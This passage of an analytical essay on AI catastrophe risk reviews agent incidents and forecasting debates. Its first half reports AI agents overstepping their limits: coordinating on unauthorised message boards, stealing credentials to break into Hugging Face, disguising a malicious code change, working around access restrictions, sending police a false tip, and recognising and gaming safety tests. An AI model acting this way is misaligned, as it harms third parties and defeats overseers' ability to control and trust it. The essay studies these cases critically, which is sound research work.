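Several conditions came together in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had tasks they couldn't complete, budgets that let many of them run for days, and a shared channel that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that usually block dangerous cybersecurity work, because the test was supposed to measure the models' full ability. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

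Removing one opportunity to communicate did not stop the agents from doing so. Agents had also built message boards in June, and their messages were erased on July 6 when OpenAI moved to a clean copy of the software system. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day, and within 24 hours of the first new run, agents were leaving each other messages again.

Other incidents help to show which conditions are essential. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that it once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. It caused no damage. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident in which agents with internet access went outside their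 task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests for several weeks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a payment or an access token, and evaded limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

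*Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that Anthropic took two months to notice. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact but cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

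An agent can therefore overstep its task without a message board or hundreds of other agents. In the common pattern, which also fits PocketOS, an agent meets an obstacle, a way around it is available, and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene. Impossible tasks make this more likely because no permitted action can complete them.

Investigators write incident reports about agents that misbehaved. To know how important obstacles are, they would also need to count the times an agent met one and stopped. Vaid's experiments include that comparison, and most agents working alone stopped or submitted an honest program that failed.

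### A larger version of the same failure

Suppose an AI developer runs thousands of research agents on its own network for months at a time. Some of the assigned problems have no acceptable solution. The agents find a way to share what they know, collect credentials, and alter the results their managers use to judge them. The developer then relies on those results to train the next model and to decide that it is safe.

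Much of this is a modest extension of what happened. The July agents divided up the work, took orders from one another and passed projects to successors with larger budgets. OpenAI said that agents continued to compromise parts of its infrastructure after July 13, activity that METR's investigation did not cover. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and suggested that it might be the last.

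Getting from there to a permanent loss of control requires further assumptions. The table lists four, along with findings that would support or count against each.

| Assumption | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause lies in training, not in one faulty benchmark | Similar attacks when the tasks are solvable | The behaviour stops once agents can report an impossible task and still get credit |
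| Cooperation lasts beyond a task | New agents resume an old group's project without instructions | New agents follow the rules even after reading old notes |
| Agents hide their actions from people | Agents falsify records that they expect people to read | Agents admit misconduct when someone asks, even in settings they take to be real |
| People can't stop them | Agents regain access after a shutdown | Shutdowns keep working against more capable models |

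Evidence on the first assumption is mixed. Several companies' models have overstepped their tasks, which suggests that the cause is not limited to ExploitGym. But the most serious cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where a model's job is to attack something.

Vaid's results count somewhat against lasting cooperation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted and stayed in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An AI system with a long memory could behave more like the agents that stayed in the conversation.

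There is some evidence that agents hide their actions from people. METR describes one July agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an inaccurate description that made the change look harmless. The scenario requires agents to mislead the developer, which is a larger step than misleading the target of an attack.

Little evidence so far supports the assumption that people can't stop the agents. The July agents lost their access when Hugging Face revoked it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Models did exploit mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, but they didn't compromise anything outside.

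The scenario also requires agents to have a more dangerous goal than getting a passing grade. The July agents gathered credentials and computing resources because these helped with their goal. The power-seeking premises rely on the same reasoning, but the July agents' goal was small. A study of how training produced that goal would be more informative than another incident report. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have done something worse. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

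### Has nothing relevant been observed?

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, argues that no one has observed any of the phenomena that a catastrophe requires: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix. The paper describes existing models as powerful but narrow statistical tools, and says that talk of extinction mostly distracts from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

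The claim about strategic awareness is now hard to defend. For several days the July agents formed plans, assigned roles, considered how a grader might catch them and gave up their own chances in order to help the group. They were wrong about the grader, but people also make strategic plans based on false beliefs. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents were "aware" in some deeper sense.

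The claim about self-improvement is still correct if it means a system that improves itself repeatedly without people. But part of this process already exists, because models write much of the code behind their successors. The paper is also right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that can't be fixed. However, this is a poor test of whether it will happen, because people could observe it only after many deaths and many failed repairs. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2035 would also have expected none by 2025.

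The paper's argument gives a good reason to reject the claim that the evidence already demonstrates a coming catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe is implausible. The Hugging Face attack changed the record within eight months of the paper's publication, which is a reason to date any claim that something has never happened.

### Whether early tests keep bad systems out

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better argument for reassurance. They say that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone gives it consequential work, and that a badly behaved system would fail there. Their example is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

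This argument is right about failures that are obvious and repeated. It also fits OpenAI's response to the attack, which was to deactivate the research model and restrict access to it. But the argument assumes that people will notice an early failure, that they will treat it as a reason to withhold the system, and that the early setting is harmless. The record from 2026 gives reasons to doubt each assumption.

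Anthropic took two months to notice the false murder tip. OpenAI's models had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and in late June one gained administrator access to the software system. An outage then led to a security investigation, but the company repaired the flaw and resumed testing, and the attack followed within days. PocketOS gave an agent power over its live database even though other companies had already reported similar deletions.

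The Hugging Face break-in also happened during an early test. Testing whether an agent can break into computers is dangerous if the agent can reach real ones. A system can therefore do serious damage before anyone decides whether to trust it with important work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be stronger if developers contained their tests better and had to explain each serious failure before releasing a related model.

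The argument is weakest for an agent that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They may be right, but early tests would then be reliable only to the extent that developers have solved that problem.

### What apes can teach AI researchers

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers raised chimpanzees among people and taught them signs. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some took this as an invented name for the animal, but she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied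 recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming attribute human traits to systems too readily, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model that threatens an engineer in a staged story may be continuing the story as the prompt suggests. To conclude that the model is protecting itself, researchers would need to change the supposed motive and check whether the behaviour changes too.

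This is a fair criticism of many staged tests and of part of METR's report. An agent's text may be a poor guide to what caused its next action, but when an agent writes that it is thrilled to have found other agents, readers naturally imagine a lonely prisoner discovering friends. An anecdote is even harder to interpret when another language model has selected and summarised the most interesting passages.

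But the criticism doesn't make the attack less real. Terrace's argument that Nim's signs weren't language depended on what the signs meant, whereas agents that take a company's private data cause harm whatever they intended. A threat model can often describe the mechanism in terms of behaviour, such as "agents with impossible tasks look for ways to influence the grader", without assuming whether the agents have anything like human motives.

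Vaid's study also shows that researchers can avoid most of these mistakes. Vaid used control groups, fixed the predictions in advance, and changed one feature at a time. The main result is a difference in how often agents cheated, which readers can interpret without inferring the agents' motives. To explain why they cheated, Vaid relies more on the experiments that changed the labels than on the agents' explanations, because written reasoning can omit the real cause.

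### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The paper warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

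The problem affects more than one developer's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, described its scenario as probably fictional while working on it.

When a model suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, researchers also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, and whether the suspicion changes what it does. If it suspected a test just as often during real work, its suspicions wouldn't help it tell the two apart, so it couldn't use them to behave well only when tested. The figure alone therefore doesn't mean that the model was hiding something in 96 percent of cases.

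*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and covered one environment, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. If larger studies confirm them, a low rate of cheating in a test could partly reflect how easy the test was to recognise.

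Researchers can make tests more realistic. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in an existing test system. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used simulated research work to check whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is mildly reassuring, but they also found that models could tell such tests from real use when asked to.

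Evaluation awareness mostly weakens evidence of good behavior, because researchers can't tell whether a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would do the same outside one. A model that behaves badly when it suspects a test could still behave badly in real use, although it may be role-playing in a scenario it treats as fictional. Behavior during real work is better evidence, which is one reason to rank field incidents above staged tests.

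A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four Claude incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A model that often suspects it is being tested could do real damage because it thinks its environment is simulated.

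### Coherent and erratic failures

A takeover would require many actions that serve the same unwanted goal. If capable models instead fail in a different way each time, the danger looks more like a series of industrial accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. For a numerical answer,

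average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence", which is zero for the first model and 100 percent for the second.

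Failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones, especially on hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues conclude that greater capability alone probably won't make failures coherent. They expect future accidents to involve more erratic behaviour. They think this makes studying faults in the goals that training rewards relatively more important than preparing for a model that consistently pursues a goal of its own.

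This is evidence against the assumption that smarter systems will automatically pursue their goals more consistently, but it doesn't rule out coherent failures. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise even if the consistent part doesn't shrink. An average over many tasks can also hide a rare situation in which most copies of a model fail in the same direction.

The Hugging Face attack was such a situation. Individual agents crashed their own systems, duplicated work and got into conflicts, and the whole project was based on a mistake about the grader. Yet hundreds of them worked towards the same goal for days, using the board to keep useful discoveries and discard many of the failures. One agent found working credentials, another found a way into the servers, and others built on these discoveries. A group like this can be effective even if most of its members are erratic,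 so researchers need to measure the coherence of groups as well as of single models.

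## Estimating the probability of an event with no precedent

Incidents and experiments can show that an AI system is able to take one step towards a catastrophe, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often the other steps follow. Forecasters and experts who have studied the question closely still give estimates, which range from about 0.1 percent to more than 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century.

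### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a model of the process, or personal judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids by combining past cases with a model. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

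Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no reliable model for predicting it either. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and even a correct date wouldn't show whether people would keep control. Carlsmith breaks the risk into six premises, but the probability he gives each one is still a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind such judgements in research or private planning, but they object to governments acting on them.

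A reader's comment under their essay raises another difficulty. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect one. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies work on controlling their products anyway. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5 percent might think the danger is small, or might think it is huge but expect people to deal with it, and those two views call for different policies.

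### How the choice of past cases changes the answer

Estimates based on precedents can take almost any value, depending on which precedents are chosen. The first three rows of the table use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is never zero.

| If advanced AI is like | Past cases | Rough probability |
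|---|---|---|
| A new technology | None of 100 major inventions caused human extinction | 1% |
| A more capable species | Four other human species alive 100,000 years ago all died out | 83% |
| A pandemic | One in 20 centuries killed over 10% of humanity | 9% per century |
| A coup | About half of attempts since 1950 succeeded | 50% per attempt |

The count of 100 inventions is arbitrary, and a count of 1,000 would give 0.1 percent. It also could not have included an extinction, because nobody would have survived to do the counting. The 83 percent figure is just as fragile. Scientists disagree about how much modern humans contributed to the extinction of other human species, and only a little over 1 percent of mammal species have died out since 1500, even though humans are more capable than all of them. The pandemic and coup figures measure different things. A pandemic that kills a tenth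 of humanity leaves most people alive, and the coup figure applies only once an AI system has tried to take power.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, accepts that the choice of reference class is never clear-cut. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, he pointed out that forecasters could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He still thinks such comparisons help. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a Greek exit was far less unusual than extinction by AI, and that no proposed reference class helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

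The whole sequence has no precedent, but past cases can inform single steps. For example, the history of coups is some evidence about what happens after a well-placed group tries to seize a state, as long as the factors that made those coups succeed would also be present with AI.

### What a rough number can do

Defenders of forecasting reply that even a rough probability is better than a vague word, since one person's "negligible" might mean one in a million and another's 1 percent. But numbers don't entirely remove this problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label.

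Putting numbers on beliefs can also show that they are inconsistent. Suppose Dana puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. Multiplying those two figures gives a chance of extinction of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated total. To be consistent, she would have to raise that total or lower one of the other two estimates.

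Updating forecasts frequently can help too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. This is encouraging, but those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right. Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 has much less evidence to update on and will wait much longer to find out.

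### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to settle the disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other risks. They gave probabilities, explained them and tried to change one another's minds, with money as an incentive.

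Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked well for some questions, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. It works less well when there is little evidence, because the safest strategy may then be to guess what everyone else will guess. The tournament's medians are now public, so later forecasters could move their answers towards them for the same reason.

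Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2.13 percent for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and domain experts gave 12 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts. A quarter of the experts put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

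Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts the concerned group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics' at 0.12 percent. The concerned group gave weight to past cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly. The two sides had heard each other's evidence, so most of the gap must have come from the assumptions they started with.

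### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's first accuracy results. Two months later, it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of 339 experts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Each problem carries a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years is about 6 percent a year. An earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. In September 2026, ten months after the panel's launch, OpenAI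 published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent by September.

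The misses aren't independent, because benchmark scores and revenue rose with the same burst of progress. Someone who misjudged that trend would have missed on nearly everything. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that benchmark scores are weak evidence of real-world effects.

Todd's comparison does weaken another of their claims. They recommended giving more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts because specialists had done worse in earlier forecasting research. But AI experts did better than superforecasters at predicting recent AI progress.

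In their later essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If scores kept falling at that rate, a model released at the end of 2026 would score about 0.07.

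This trend counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. A fair test would compare current models with trained teams on the same geopolitical questions. Even a clear win for AI wouldn't settle the argument about extinction, because a model can't have a track record on extinction either.

### Why skill at one doesn't ensure skill at the other

A physicist in 1939 might have correctly predicted an atomic bomb by 1945, but would still have had to guess whether governments would use such bombs in the next war, or build tens of thousands of them and mostly not use them. Similarly, someone who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves, but not of whether AI systems will seek power or how governments will respond.

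The tournament's most and least concerned participants agreed surprisingly well in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same thing by 2030, we won't be able to tell from the events of 2030 which group is right about 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a mathematical reason to distrust track records here. Imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. The probabilities of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred. It worsens the forecaster's Brier score by an average of

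0.01 × 0.01²/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Distinguishing that from luck would take around a trillion forecasts. Yet the same forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If the forecaster gave each of 300 independent rare events a 1 percent chance and none happened, there would be reason to doubt the forecasts, because if they were right, the chance of that outcome would be only about 5 percent. So researchers could detect this kind of exaggeration by asking only about rare events. But they would need hundreds of questions about rare events with known answers, and someone good at forecasting dam failures might still be bad at forecasting AI.

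Progress forecasts affect estimates of catastrophe indirectly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a LEAP survey in May and June, experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares their medians with those from 2022.

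| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 panel had different members and answered a conditional question, so the table doesn't show whether experts have become more or less worried. But it shows how much the panel's estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. An expert who accepted these medians and moved from certainty about slow progress to even odds on each scenario would raise their estimate for 2100 from 2 to 6 percent. Neither the 2 percent nor the 10 percent median can be checked against a record of past forecasts.

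The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70 percent chance and experts 62 percent. So in 2022 superforecasters thought AI would probably cause serious harm but, as in their review of Carlsmith's argument, doubted that the harm would grow to an enormous scale. Accidents that kill 50 people also have many precedents, so there is more reason to trust a forecast of one.

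### What surveys of researchers measure

Another approach is to survey AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of unease among the respondents, but not an estimate of risk. A researcher might want to slow down over a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, or continue despite a 20 percent chance for fear that a rival will get there first. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a moderate position with a drastic one. The result applies to the whole profession only if the respondents resemble the researchers who didn't answer.

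The possible effect of nonresponse is easier to measure in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents, or about 7 percent of those invited, gave at least a 5 percent chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If everyone else had answered, the share giving at least 5 percent could in principle have been anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

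Neither extreme is likely, but people who find the questions misguided may well refuse to answer them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. The survey's organiser argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underestimated how robust the methods are because of misunderstandings.

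Wording can matter as much as the sample. The same survey produced a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation, although the two milestones sound almost the same. LEAP also had a wording problem, described in a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel had predicted that 23 percent of its members would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but the report presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The Institute corrected the text after readers objected.

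A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about this threat. But a researcher who is most worried about misinformation might also think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction.

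Specialists in existential risk give much higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is high are more likely to choose this work, so the figure partly reflects who attended. Knowledge of the arguments may also matter. In another survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

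### Belief and plausibility

A 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). To most other people, it sounds like a failure rate that nobody would accept in an aircraft. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating what the evidence supports from what it does not rule out.

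Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6. The two blank sides are 2/6 evidence against a star, and subtracting that from 1 gives a plausibility of 4/6. The 3/6 gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance.

Estimating a single probability requires an assumption about the unseen sides. If they resemble the visible ones, the estimate is 1/3. If each unseen side has an even chance of having a star, the expected total is two and a half stars and the estimate is 5/12.

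Suppose the player loses $6 whenever a star comes up and can buy insurance for one roll. The expected loss is $1 if none of the unseen sides has a star and $4 if all of them do. Whatever is on the unseen sides, the insurance is worth buying if it costs less than $1 and not worth buying if it costs more than $4. The interval therefore helps a decision-maker identify choices that don't depend on the guess. It also shows the value of finding out more, since looking at one unseen side reduces the gap between the lowest and highest possible expected loss from $3 to $2.

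If the insurance costs $2.25, though, the interval doesn't determine whether to buy it. A player who puts the probability at 1/3 will refuse it and one who puts it at 5/12 will buy it, but a player who has only the interval still needs a rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Most decisions about AI are likely to have this problem. Lohn considers experts who put the chance of extinction at 25 percent but have almost no evidence either way. Their belief might be 0.1 percent and their plausibility 99.7 percent, a range that excludes almost no probabilities.

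The method can still help locate the source of a disagreement. Lohn compares these experts with sceptics whose estimate is 0.1 percent, 250 times lower. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, if the sceptics had strong evidence against it and the worried experts had hardly any. In that case, the two groups should examine the sceptics' reasons for expecting to avoid a catastrophe rather than argue about the evidence for one.

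Combining the opinions of several experts is harder. Suppose one is 15 percent certain of catastrophe, another is 20 percent certain, and their evidence is independent. If neither has any evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief in it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If they instead assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to safety, one standard rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 4.2 percent and another gives 3 percent. The second rule treats their conflict as ignorance, which raises the plausibility of catastrophe to 32 percent. AI experts have often read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent, and Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for such cases.

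Lohn admits that these varied results are an important shortcoming, and that people may be no better at judging belief than probability. When experts conflict, belief and plausibility may not mark the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. A government that looked only at belief would ignore a disaster until evidence appeared, while looking only at plausibility would make it take seriously anything that nobody had ruled out.

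Lohn proposes that officials keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it happening. The extra answers would show how easily the probability could change. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the belief in catastrophe by the sum of the beliefs in catastrophe and in safety. For an expert with a belief of 0.1 percent in catastrophe and 0.3 percent in safety, the probability is 25 percent. If new evidence raised the belief in catastrophe to just 0.2 percent, the probability would rise to 40 percent.

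## How much evidence a policy needs

Governments have to choose AI policies while well-informed people still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about the chance of a catastrophe. Some policies impose a small burden, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents. Others impose a very large one, such as taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people, which the US government did in June 2026. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about how good the evidence must be before a government chooses a policy with a very large burden.

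### Asteroids and nuclear war

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, so the 2 percent reflected their uncertainty about that path. Further measurements soon settled the question. But when an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, more observation won't settle the question, because the outcome depends on decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet.

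In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use this contrast to define a speculative risk as one where nobody knows whether the risk is zero, but further observation or research might determine this. An impact by the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war isn't. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because the case for it rests on assumptions that research could test, such as whether a badly flawed system could get through early trials unnoticed.

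They want governments to respond to speculative risks by funding research that reduces the uncertainty, and by preferring policies that would do little harm if the key assumptions behind them proved wrong. The AI Futures Project nevertheless takes them to mean that policymakers should give such risks low priority. That reading is reasonable in practice, since they reject most measures designed specifically to stop a superintelligent AI.

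### Whether the distinction holds

The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction is incoherent, because nobody can calculate an objective probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Forecasters could start from a base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but they would abandon it if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television.

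The Project adds that a god who knew the future would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. People lack some decisive facts in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The Project accepts that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree.

The definition depends on whether a risk might be zero, not on how precisely anyone can measure it, so the spread of forecasts doesn't refute it. Forecasters who put the probability of nuclear war at 16 percent and 40 percent agree that it could happen. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and one has used them. Nobody has comparable knowledge about an AI takeover, because at least one necessary step, an AI system that people can't stop, has never been observed.

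The point about foreknowledge is more damaging. YR4's path was fixed, so telescope observations could bring the estimated probability of an impact down to almost nothing. The risk from AI also depends on what companies and governments decide to build, and research can't reveal decisions they haven't made yet. Research might show that the risk is zero. If it showed that the risk isn't zero, the remaining uncertainty would be much more like the uncertainty about nuclear war.

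The Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their standard to the harms that worry them most. For example, they expect AI to erode social trust, but nobody knows whether it will, and it might even increase trust. By their own definition, this risk seems speculative too. They can reply that supporting a free press would be worthwhile even if AI didn't erode trust. That is true, but then the reason to act is that the policy is good, and whether the risk is speculative matters little.

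### When waiting is safe

The AI Futures Project also objects that, even if the distinction made sense, giving speculative risks low priority would repeat a mistake from early 2020. On March 3, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about Covid. "Growthers" saw the virus spreading quickly in Wuhan and extrapolated to a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were rare and distrusted the extrapolation, even if they couldn't say exactly where it would fail. The Project thinks that people who dismiss speculative risks reason like the base-raters and treat great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that they are safe.

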